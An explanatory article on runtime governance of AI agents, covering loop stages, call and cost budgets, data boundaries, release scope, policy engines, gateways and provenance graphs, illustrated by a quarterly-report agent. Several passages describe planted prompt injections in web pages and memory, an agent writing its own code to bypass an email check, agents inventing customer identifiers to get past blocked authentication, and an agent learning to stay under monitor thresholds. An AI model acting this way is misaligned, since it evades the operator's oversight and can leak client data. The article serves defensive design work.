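# Tracking data, budgets, data access and release at every stage of an AI agent's actions

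## An agent action, its stages and the five limits placed on it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs the loop. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions that the software can run at the model's request, such as a database query, a web fetch or an email. Each request is a tool call. An agent with access to several business systems can read the wrong records, run up a large bill, or send out something that can't be recalled. Organisations that operate agents therefore try to hold them to five limits: a record of where the agent's data and actions came from, a cap on tool calls, a cap on cost, a boundary on the data it can reach, and a scope for what it may send out or change.

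### How the loop runs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into three repeating steps: planning how to make progress, acting through a tool, and observing the outcome. The paper uses the word "harness" for the software that turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input. The model produces text that names a tool and supplies the inputs, and the harness runs the call, so the model never touches a database or mail server directly. An operator can step in between the request and the call.

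Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a short session in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a code file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then calls tools to read two files, edit one of them and rerun the tests, which now pass. It ends the loop by replying in plain text with no tool call. The model produced each request after receiving the previous result, so a different failure in the first test run could have led to a different second step. The sequence of steps an agent has taken so far is its path. By default, the path can continue until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's software lets developers cap the number of turns and the dollars spent, but neither cap applies unless the developer sets it.

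### The quarterly report, stage by stage

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives an example with more at stake. An employee asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report. The agent reads customer records and a finance database, fetches competitors' prices from the web and, in this version, emails the result to a client. The work passes through eight stages.

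1. Task received. The employee's request goes in. The model gets something longer: the request plus the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of tools and any earlier conversation. The employee sets the aim, and the operator has already settled which tools exist.
2. Data retrieved. A query goes to the customer records or the finance database, and rows come back. The model usually writes the query, while the database's own permissions settle which rows it returns. Those permissions are often coarse. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes connectors, the adapters that link an agent to business systems, which open a whole mailbox for a task that concerns one thread.
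3. Tool chosen. The request, the instructions and the rows retrieved so far go in, and the name of a tool comes out: the web fetch, and later the email tool. The model makes this choice.
4. Arguments filled in. From the same material the model produces the details of the call, such as the web address to fetch, or the recipient, text and attachment of the email. Tallam separates this stage from the choice of tool because the permissions can differ. An agent may have leave to send email and no leave to send it to this address.
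5. Call executed. The tool name and the arguments go in, and an effect comes out: a request reaches the competitor's website, or a message reaches the mail server. The harness decides whether this happens, along with any checks that the operator has placed in front of it. According to Tallam this is the last point at which anyone can refuse without having to undo something.
6. Result read back. The competitor's page comes in, and the harness adds its text to the model's context, the body of text from which the model works. The operator can filter or shorten the page, but its author chose the words, and they may include planted instructions for agents to follow.
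7. Memory written or work delegated. Out of its context the agent may save a note for next quarter, or hand the charts to a second agent with part of its own authority and budget. The model proposes this, and the operator's configuration settles whether it is possible.
8. Output released. The finished report goes in, and an email in the client's inbox comes out. The model proposes the sending. An operator's rule or a human approver may have the last word.

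These stages repeat within a run. Each of the three reads is normally a tool call, and so is the email, so the run passes through choice, arguments, execution and reading back at least four times. The release at the end is also an execution. Other authors divide the same process differently. Tallam counts seven points, from forming a plan to sealing an audit record, while *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the three phases of perception, cognition and execution. Kaptein and colleagues note that coarser steps leave fewer places to apply a rule. For example, a system that treats "prepare and send the report" as one step can only approve or refuse the whole of it.

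### The five limits

Lineage is the record that links an output or effect to the data, instructions, model calls and approvals that produced it. If the client disputes a revenue figure, the operator can use lineage to trace it from the sentence in the report back to the query that returned it. Lineage becomes a limit only when the operator makes it a condition for proceeding, for example by holding back any report that contains a figure with no traceable source.

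The caps on tool calls and cost are both budgets, limits on a quantity that the agent uses up. An agent can easily reach one cap without coming near the other. Fetching the same price page two hundred times may cost little money, whereas a single query that returns the entire customer table can send an enormous number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually bill) through the model. Both caps are also hard to set in advance. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands.

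A data boundary limits which data a task can read, by source, row, field or cumulative amount. For the quarterly report, it might allow access to the customer database but not the personnel files, return only this client's rows, leave out bank details, and stop after a set total of records. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should run with no more authority than its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

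Release scope is the limit on what an action may send out or change, for which recipients and in which environment. The definition has to cover both sending and changing because an agent does both through the same kind of tool call. "Release" has no settled meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder use it for disclosure and list unauthorised modification as a separate violation, while software teams use it for publishing a new version of a program.

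In the example, the recipient part allows only the client's named contact. The content part allows the client's own figures and the published competitor prices. It might exclude the company's profit margins even though the agent had to read them to work out the figures, which is why a data boundary cannot replace a release scope. The environment part covers where the action takes effect. Companies often keep a test copy of their systems beside the production systems that customers depend on. An email sent through a test server can stop at a dummy inbox, while the same email sent through the production server reaches the client, and the two tool calls may look identical.

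Release also happens before the last stage. When the agent fetches the competitor's page, it sends the web address to the competitor's server, and that address can contain data. Release scope no longer applies once data reaches the client's inbox. Saltzer and Schroeder described a further aim, "putting strings on information", which means controlling what recipients do with information after they receive it. Such control would stop a tax adviser from passing a client's income details to a firm that compiles mailing lists, for example. Saltzer and Schroeder found that few systems attempted this, and those that did were incomplete.

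| Limit | Stages where a check can apply | A refusal in the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | All eight | Hold the email because one revenue figure has no link to a query |
| Cap on tool calls | Tool chosen, call executed, work delegated | Refuse the 21st call under a cap of 20 |
| Cap on cost | Every stage that runs the model or a paid tool | Stop before the model reads a page too long for the money left |
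| Data boundary | Data retrieved, arguments filled in, result read back, work delegated | Withhold the rows of other customers |
| Release scope | Arguments filled in, call executed, memory written or work delegated, output released | Refuse an address outside the client's company |

### Instructions, enforcement points and logs

Suppose the operator wants no customer data to leave the company without approval. The operator can write that into the prompt, put a check in front of the email tool, or read the log the next morning.

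Kaptein and colleagues accept that an instruction in the prompt makes an agent less likely to send the data. But the model may ignore or misread the instruction, or planted text in a retrieved document may override it, and no mechanism then stops the email. Anthropic likewise says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the software enforces the permission rules, and instructions in the prompt shape what the model attempts but not what the software allows.

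An enforcement point is software outside the model that can refuse a step before it happens. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it regardless of what the model decides. According to Anthropic, the model receives the rejection as the result of its call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A model blocked from emailing a report may therefore try to upload it to a shared folder, so the operator needs a check there too.

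Where a check runs also matters. Many agent frameworks run guardrails inside the agent's own process. Kaptein and colleagues class these as self-regulation, because an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. Zou and colleagues point out that a check may approve a tool call after inspecting its arguments, but the tool may then start another program that does something the arguments never mentioned. Human reviewers who face a long queue and a lot of context may approve by reflex, and the agent's earlier steps may already contain a violation by the time a reviewer sees the request.

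A log supports detection and repair. It is sometimes all an operator can get, such as when a vendor runs the agent and shares records of its steps but offers no way to intercept the steps themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder call this approach compromise recording and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can take the papers but leaves damage that the owner will notice. This is very useful when the owner can still respond, as when an army can replace a stolen battle plan. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the approach in computers, where a clever attacker can erase the traces. In the quarterly report example, the operator would learn from the log that another customer's figures had gone to the client, but by then the client could already have read them.

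Tallam distinguishes being present at a stage from intervening there. A check that lets a call through has still observed it, and later checks can use that history to apply rules that depend on earlier steps.

### Complete mediation

An enforcement point on the email tool does little if the agent can send mail some other way. Complete mediation is the condition that every route to a protected resource or effect passes through an enforcement point. The phrase comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. For example, if the client's contact leaves the firm on Tuesday, an approval of that address from Monday should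 not authorize an email on Wednesday.

The idea is slightly older than the phrase and appears in Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the United States Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The monitor had to resist tampering, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson then applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and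 its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

The Honeywell problem recurs whenever agents can run code. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a small helper function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that contains the check. They assume that the environment in which the agent runs intercepts its actions, and they leave open how to guarantee this for agents that can modify themselves. Complete mediation also doesn't ensure that the rules are good, since a system can check every route and apply a bad rule at each one.

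### Why the limits are hard to enforce at every stage

In conventional software, a programmer fixes the order of steps, and a reviewer can examine it before the software runs. An agent's steps are determined during the run. Given the same request, the same agent may query the finance database first on Monday, start with the web on Tuesday, and hand half the work to another agent on Wednesday. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that no design-time review can verify an agent's behaviour, because that behaviour can differ from run to run. The operator has to write rules for steps that nobody has listed, and place checks where those steps might lead.

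Those places belong to different people. In the quarterly report example, the finance department may own the database, a software vendor the customer records, a competitor the website and the client the receiving inbox. Even inside one company, Tallam observes, four systems can each make a separate decision about a single agent action: the network firewall, the identity provider, the check on the machine and the data classification gate. Each system works from partial information and writes its own log, and all four can approve an action that exceeds the agent's authority. Tallam proposes making one central decision that the four systems then carry out. The evidence for this so far is a structural argument and tests of the decision software alone, without a trial on a live agent benchmark.

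A central decision can apply only to systems that the operator controls. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of interacting agents by how far that control extends: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An operator who runs both the report agent and the agent that draws its charts can impose all five limits on both. If the client's own agent opens the email and acts on it, the operator's limits apply to that agent only if the two companies have agreed on common rules.

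## Checks that take earlier steps into account

The agent that prepares the quarterly report needs permission to read customer records and send email. Suppose it reads every customer's records and then emails them to an address outside the company. Each step passes its own check because the agent may read the database and may send email, but together the two steps leak the customer list.

Kaptein and colleagues note that a content filter can detect a social security number in the email, but can't detect that the agent read confidential deal data before writing it. If the agent describes the deal in ordinary prose, the filter may have nothing to match. To refuse this email, a check needs some record of the agent's earlier steps.

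### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. Each completed step on the path has a type, an input and an output. Before the next step runs, software called the policy engine evaluates every policy that the organisation has adopted. Policy $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0, 1]$$

The agent's identity $A$ includes registered details such as its purpose and owner, and $P_i$ is the path up to step $i$. The proposed action $s^*$ has a type and an input but no output yet. The organisational state $\Sigma$ consists of facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which data other agents have opened. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy.

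One of the paper's sample policies covers the leak described above. The organisation gives each data source a sensitivity level, and the engine records the highest level the task has touched. If the proposed action sends data outside the company, the policy returns that level divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it returns 0. For example, if the scale runs to 4 and customer records are at level 3, an external email scores 0 before the agent has read anything sensitive and 0.75 after it has read the customer records. Instead of rereading the whole path, the engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and the number of steps, which are enough for all the sample policies in the paper.

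This rule is coarse. Once the agent has read the customer records, an email containing the canteen menu also scores 0.75, because the score depends on what the agent has read, not on what it is sending. Labels that stay with the data as it moves allow a finer distinction.

The engine combines the scores of all policies into one:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If the exfiltration policy returns 0.75 and another policy returns 0.2, the combined score $v_i$ is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. The organisation sets the thresholds that determine whether the engine allows, pauses or blocks the action. The paper interprets $v_i$ as the probability of violating at least one policy, but this holds only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when the same database read raises the scores of two policies.

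The organisation then aims to get as much value as possible from completed tasks while keeping expected violations under a chosen bound. An engine that blocks everything satisfies the bound but completes no tasks. The formula scores each task by its last step, which fits badly with the sample policy. If an agent emails out the customer list and then saves a note to itself, its last step has an exfiltration score of 0, so the formula doesn't count the leak.

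The paper reports no experiment, so it has no data on how well a policy engine of this kind works in practice. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine, and the paper uses that product as its reference implementation. This affiliation doesn't weaken the argument that some violations exist only at the level of the path, because the database example is enough to establish it.

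### Access control and prompts in the same terms

Static access control fits the definition as a special case. A list of permitted tools amounts to the policy

$$\pi_{\text{access}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the action's type is on the agent's list} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The permission check ignores the agent's earlier steps, the details of the action and the state of the organisation. The agent has the same permission to send email whether it has read nothing or the entire customer database. An operator can still prevent the leak by removing the agent's permission to read the database or to send email, but then the agent can't prepare and send the report.

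Some older access rules depend on a person's earlier actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites the Brewer-Nash or "Chinese Wall" model, under which a person who has opened one company's files loses access to its competitors' files. That model governs which files someone may open, but it has no rule about reading a file and then sending an email.

A prompt doesn't fit the definition, because it returns no score and refuses nothing. (The abstract by Kaptein and colleagues calls prompting a special case too, but their formal section contradicts this.) A prompt changes how often the model proposes each path. Suppose an agent leaks data in 2 runs out of 100, and a firm instruction reduces this to 1 in 1,000. This is a large improvement, but an organisation that runs the agent 10,000 times should still expect about ten leaks.

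### One retrieval, seven points

To enforce a path-dependent rule, a system must collect the history and apply it in the right places. Tallam assigns both jobs to the "reasoning plane", a central decision-maker that directs a company's network, identity, machine and data systems. Those four systems are the other planes in the five-plane architecture. The reasoning plane is present at seven points in the agent's loop. The table follows the report agent as it retrieves one client's invoices.

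| Point | What the reasoning plane checks | What goes on to the next point |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formed | Whether the whole plan (read invoices, fetch prices, email the client) fits the authority that the employee delegated | The plan and the chain of delegation |
| Context retrieved | Which records this task justifies reading | An instruction that limits the search to this client's invoices |
| Tool chosen | Whether this agent may use the database tool at this stage of the plan | The tool, with its permissions narrowed for this step |
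| Arguments filled in | The values in the query and where they came from | The query, perhaps with a token in place of a raw account number |
| Call committed | Whether the action may now take effect outside the agent | The call, along with a saved checkpoint |
| Output returned | The content and origin of the rows | The rows, perhaps edited, and an updated session history |
| Audit record sealed | Whether the record is complete and matches the decision | The sealed record |

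The retrieval is a tool call, so the limit set at the second point must stay in force until the query runs at the fifth. By then the identity provider has issued a short-lived credential that covers only the narrowed permission, the network allows a connection to the database at a set rate, and the machine has passed its check. If any system that must confirm the action reports a failure, the action does not go ahead.

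Tallam lets a policy skip the wait for low-stakes actions and undo the effect later if a slower system fails. This is a weak remedy for retrieval, because deleting the rows afterwards does not undo what the model has already done with them.

The next pass takes into account the history collected in this one. A session rule can bar an agent that has read customer A's records from reading customer B's in the same session, even though the second query would be acceptable in a fresh session. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, refer it to a higher authority, narrow the agent's permissions, rewrite the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back to a checkpoint.

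The first point in the table is the most valuable and the hardest to use. Someone who could read a plan in advance would see the combination of database read and external email before either happens. But many agents decide one step at a time, and their "plan" is just the text that the model is about to produce. Tallam concedes that most current agent software offers little to attach a check to at this point. Existing systems mostly intervene just before the call runs, when they have the least information about what the agent is trying to do.

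### Six conditions for the report email

Muruaga puts the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway allows an action only if six conditions hold. For the email that carries the quarterly report, the conditions apply as follows.

1. Identity. The gateway can tie the request to a verified member of the chain that runs from the employee to the agent.
2. Scope, combinations and budget. The agent's scope covers sending email, this target and this class of data. The email does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions, and it fits under ceilings on matters such as irreversible effects and computing cost.
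3. Context. The request belongs to this task, this policy version and these parameters, so nobody can reuse last quarter's authorisation.
4. Approval. The gateway computes a weighted sum of irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity. With equal weights and values of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, the email scores 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the agent needs a single-use approval for exactly this message.
5. Evidence. The gateway can write a record of the action to an append-only store before the action runs. If it can't reach the store, it refuses the email.
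6. Intent. The email fits the task that the employee declared at the start, which might allow messages only to the client's domain.

The fifth condition means that every action leaves a record, and also that a logging outage stops every agent behind the gateway.

The rule on combinations is the part that depends on the path. A ban on reading confidential data and sending externally in the same session would stop the leak of the customer list, but it would also stop the report, which requires both actions. Muruaga lets the declared intent lift the ban on a pair of actions if it explicitly authorises both before the session begins. The operator would have to lift the ban for the report, and protection would then depend on the limits on recipients and on the approval. The gateway doesn't examine the content of individual calls, so another customer's figures could still go to the right client.

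An attacker might also avoid the forbidden pair by having the agent read a confidential file, write its contents to a second file and then send that file to a colleague. The gateway can ban this ordered sequence, and the ban applies whatever the declared intent.

Muruaga first tested the rules without a live model, on InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 attacks. For each attack, the test checked whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's call given the actions before it. The gateway refused all 544 attempts to steal data. Of the 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm, 60.4% got through, because they needed only one permitted action. Removing one forbidden pair from the list let 39.9% of the data thefts succeed.

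A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To imitate a model that an attacker fully controls, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the gateway, data theft and unauthorised transfers succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the type. The gateway reduced this to 0%, and reduced the success rate of deletions and similar damage from 38.6% to 4.0%. Eighteen attacks still succeeded across 609 combinations of task and attack, and 14 of these used a kind of action that the legitimate task also needed, such as creating a calendar event.

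Muruaga also ran Progent, a rival system with hand-written rules for individual tools, on the same benchmark. Progent stopped every attack too, so these results don't establish that only a path-dependent rule could have stopped the thefts. Progent's agents also completed slightly more tasks.

### When checks help an agent finish its task

In separate AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed fewer user tasks with the gateway in place. The share completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human granted the approvals.

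*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found a setting where checks raised task success. It used τ²-bench's airline tasks, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and the benchmark scores the final state of the booking database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so if the agent cancels a ticket that the written policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the booking is gone and the tool reports no error. With GPT-4o mini, a low-cost model from 2024, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way.

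The researchers added four "gates", small programs that read the proposed call and the database before any change and either allow the call or reject it with a reason. Each blocks one kind of call: ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, or changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session. They ran 50 tasks five times each with and without the gates, and the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with them. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent got right on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

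The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate rejected something. The success rate on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be chance. When the right outcome is to leave a booking alone, blocking the forbidden cancellation can leave the database correct even if the agent does nothing else useful. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Runs with the gates handled it correctly 16 times out of 16, and setups without them did so at most 1 time in 16.

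The gates failed to help in several other places:

- In the retail part of the benchmark the tools already enforce most of their own rules. Success on eight tasks went from 62.5% to 57.8%, within the range of chance, and a coding error in a gate explains most of the drop.
- On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, the gate never rejected anything.
- The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 rejections.
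- In one airline task the agent ran into the same rejection again and again and failed all five attempts.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since they didn't repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. They also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, and they didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt.

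The study offers little support for path-dependent rules specifically. The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all the gain and needs only the current state of the booking. The one gate that depends on earlier steps, the rule about reading a record first, was right in 70 of 90 rejections, and success rose slightly when the researchers removed it from a larger set of gates.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a much worse outcome on the predecessor of the same benchmark. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues tested two small open-weight models behind a system that blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked an action, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past authentication, and the system blocked those attempts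 too. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, because it comes from one unreplicated study in one domain. Models this small may also fail many of the tasks even when nothing is blocked.

Part of the difference probably comes from what happens after a refusal. A gate that returns a reason gives the agent information it can use to choose another action, although Reddy and colleagues did not measure how much of their gain came from those messages. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, goes further and steers the model towards a permitted tool call while it is still generating the text. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C replaces only one action at a time, so an agent whose whole approach is forbidden still has to find a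 different approach.

Each of these checks runs before an individual step, and Dantas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of such systems cover one step or a short stretch of steps. Even a check that takes earlier steps into account doesn't cover later ones. Say the report agent loads every customer's records to calculate an industry average. This is allowed, but twenty steps later the engine blocks the email to the client because of it, and the work is wasted. Verifying the whole plan in advance would avoid this, but the systems that do so have handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions, and they need a plan that doesn't change along the way.

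### Shared state, probabilities and unforeseen paths

Some violations show up only when the paths of several agents are combined. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that separates its advisory agent from its trading agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task. The reply may give the advisory agent trading information on top of the deal data it already holds, even though both agents stayed within their permissions. The engine needs a ledger that covers both agents to catch this.

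Such a ledger has to be up to date when each decision is made. If an entry takes half a second to arrive and another agent makes a request in that time, the engine uses old information. Kyvvu's product allows such delays, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. Muruaga's guarantee assumes that the gateway considers actions one at a time, which avoids this problem but makes concurrent agents wait. His gateway also starts each session with an empty history, so it doesn't stop an agent that reads confidential data in one session and sends data in the next. A history that never resets would fix this, but after enough tasks nearly every agent would have a confidential read on record.

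When an agent delegates to a helper agent, Kaptein and colleagues would add at least the highest sensitivity level and any applicable barriers from the helper's path to the calling agent's record. They leave open whether the helper's violations should count against the calling agent.

The probabilities are a weak point too. The score of 0.75 for the report email came from dividing two numbers on a scale that somebody chose. It would be a real probability only if about 75 out of 100 such emails were violations. Checking this would require a set of recorded paths in which people have marked the violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that no large enough set exists. Kyvvu's product treats its scores as measures of severity instead. Combining scores also causes a problem as policies accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of about 0.40, which could block an action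 that no single policy would have stopped.

ProbGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, learns from recorded runs how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and warns when a violation becomes likely. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% in simulated household tasks, with 80.4% of tasks still completed. But it needs earlier runs from the same domain, and its developers tested it in only two domains.

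The hardest part is writing rules for paths that nobody foresaw. Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if the outcome requires some pair of actions and that pair is on the list of forbidden pairs. When the agent proposes the second action, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. In the AgentDojo test, however, the list did not include reading followed by deleting, and four file deletions succeeded. Muruaga offers a measure of how complete a list is, but it counts only the bad outcomes that the operator thought to write down.

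Having a model translate written policies into formal rules would save labour, but errors in translation can go unnoticed, and a policy engine will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of translation into a formal planning language, in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

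These checks assume that the agent isn't planning around them. Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but called it fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to keep every step under the threshold and still reach a forbidden result. They suggested that the engine simulate how the path might continue before it allows the next step. The simulation would probably need a language model, whose output varies from run to run. But their definition requires a policy to give the same answer every time so that an auditor can reproduce it.

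## Recording where data and actions came from

These checks rely on a record of earlier steps, which also helps people investigate later if something looks wrong. If the client disputes a revenue figure, the operator needs the record of every step that led to the email. Tracing the figure to a query may not be enough, because the error could also have come from the model, its instructions or another tool result.

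Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this chain "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, decision and action to the effect, and each handoff between agents gets its own entry. For the report email, a usable record would hold at least the following:

- Sources: the text of each query, the rows that came back, the address and content of each web page, and the time of each read. The database may return different figures next week.
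- Model: the exact version that answered, with its settings.
- Instructions: the employee's request and the system prompt as it stood at that moment.
- Tool results: everything that came back from a tool and entered the model's context, including error messages.
- Approval: who approved the email, when, and the exact text and recipient they saw.
- Effect: the message that the mail server accepted.

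The older and more common use of provenance records is to explain an action afterward, but some systems also use them to refuse an action before it happens.

### The record as a graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, represent an agent's run as a graph. It contains two kinds of item. Artifacts have content, such as a row, a web page or a draft. Events have an actor, a start and an end, such as a query or a model call. The distinction comes from PROV, a general standard for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium. A simplified graph of the report email looks like this:

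```
finance query ---> revenue rows ---+
web fetch -------> price page -----+
system prompt ---------------------+--> model call --> report draft --+
employee's request ----------------+                                  |

v
                              manager's approval ---------------> email call

|

v

message in client's inbox
```

The operator can explain the message by following the arrows backwards from the inbox. Following them forwards from a faulty price page shows everything that page might have affected.

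An ordinary trace of the same run is a list of timed events:

```
09:00:02   database query   40 rows returned
09:00:06   web fetch        1 page returned
09:00:11   model call       6,100 tokens in, 900 out
09:04:30   approval         granted
09:04:31   email            accepted by mail server
```

The trace helps find the step that took four minutes and shows that the agent fetched a page before it sent an email. But as Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instruction or the model itself. An investigator needs to know this if the page contained planted instructions. One event can follow another without depending on it, so Wang and colleagues store the order of events as timestamps and never as an arrow.

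The graph has nine types of arrow in four families. Each family is used to answer a different question and needs a different kind of evidence.

| Relations | Question about the report | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | Which rows went into the model call? | The agent's software logs it, although updates to memory may need inference if the store doesn't number its versions |
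| Derive | Is the growth percentage a transformation of the revenue rows? | Compare the two contents |
| Trigger, depend on | Would the email have gone elsewhere without the price page? | Rerun the step without the page, or track how information flows through the run |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Do the rows justify the sentence "revenue grew 8%"? | A person or a model reads both and judges |

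More detailed logging helps only with the first row of the table. Wang and colleagues conclude that an operator who wants auditable records should log individual steps and spend the remaining budget on making steps rerunnable and on reviewers who judge claims. Logging every token would cost more and still not show what depended on what. They derive this recommendation from their definitions and haven't tested it on a deployed system.

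Agents can also annotate their own work with citations and explanations. Wang and colleagues treat these self-reports as the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note without mentioning it.

### What tracing standards capture

Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for spans that record creating and running an agent, and several of these fields relate to where data and actions came from.

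| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Name of the model requested | Required if available |
| Name of the model that answered | Recommended |
| Version of the agent | Required if available |
| Identifier of the data source | Required if applicable |
| Number of tokens read and written | Recommended |
| System instructions and chat history | Off unless the developer opts in |

By default, a trace of the report would show that the model read 6,100 tokens but not what they contained. This keeps customer data out of the tracing system, but then nobody can compare the disputed figure with the rows the model saw. The data source field identifies the finance database but not the rows. None of these fields links a sentence to a row or an approval to a message, so an operator who wants those links has to add them.

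Even the model's identity can be uncertain. A developer may request "gpt-4" and receive an answer from the dated version "gpt-4-0613". A lineage record needs the dated version, which the conventions recommend recording but do not require. The provider field may also be wrong, because many companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and the tracing software may be unable to tell which company is providing the model.

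The conventions are still changing. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by 21 August. Their status is still "Development". OpenTelemetry also advises existing tools to keep using their older version by default, so two systems in one company may record the same event under different names.

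### Where the links break

In the graph of the report email, four arrows enter the model call and one leaves it. The model processes its whole context together, and ordinary logging doesn't record which parts affected the output, so the graph shows only what could have influenced the draft.

An investigator can test whether an input influenced a step by removing that input and running the step again. AgenTracer, one of the systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues, replays failed runs with changes and injects faults to locate the agent and the step responsible. Model output varies, so a single rerun proves little, and repeated runs take a lot of computation. If 19 out of 20 runs with the price page use a strange address and none of 20 runs without it do, the page is almost certainly the cause. But if the same revenue figure appears in both the database rows and an old note, removing either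 one may change nothing, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Influence also differs from justification. A false note in memory can cause an agent to send an email without being evidence for anything the email says. An investigator who wants to know why the agent sent the email needs a record of what influenced the agent, while a client who wants to know whether a figure in the email is right needs the evidence for that figure.

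Agents can also break these links when they summarize long histories to save space. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can score well on recall tests while losing its sources. "Revenue grew about 8% this year" may be accurate enough for the next report, but it no longer identifies the query, date or currency. No later step can restore these details unless the summary keeps a link to the original. Some memory systems do better by storing each fact with the period in which it was true. However, Ding and colleagues note that nobody has shown that those links survive every later change.

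Memory also persists after the task that created it. Suppose the competitor's price page contains a planted line in March that gives a new address for client reports, and the agent saves it as a note. In June the agent reads the note and uses the address. The trace of the June run contains the memory read but not the web page, so the investigator needs a link from the note to the March run to find the page.

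Ding and colleagues describe what each stored item would need as a record with eight fields:

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

Here $v$ is the content, such as the new address. The authority $a$ identifies who or what allowed the item to influence actions, and the scope $c$ limits the users, tasks and tools it applies to. $m$ records whether later information may replace the item. The provenance $p$ lists the item's sources and how the agent transformed them, and $r$ links the item to the decisions it has influenced. The type $k$ separates evidence from preferences, policies, skills and commitments, and $\tau$ is the time. With these fields filled in, the agent in the June run would have found that the address had no authority and that its only source was a web page. According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems explicitly store only $v$.

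Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they rated seven memory systems. All seven supported writing and retrieval at least in part, but none fully supported detecting conflicts between memories or checking a memory against its evidence. Only security tools that track information from outside the memory scored higher on these points.

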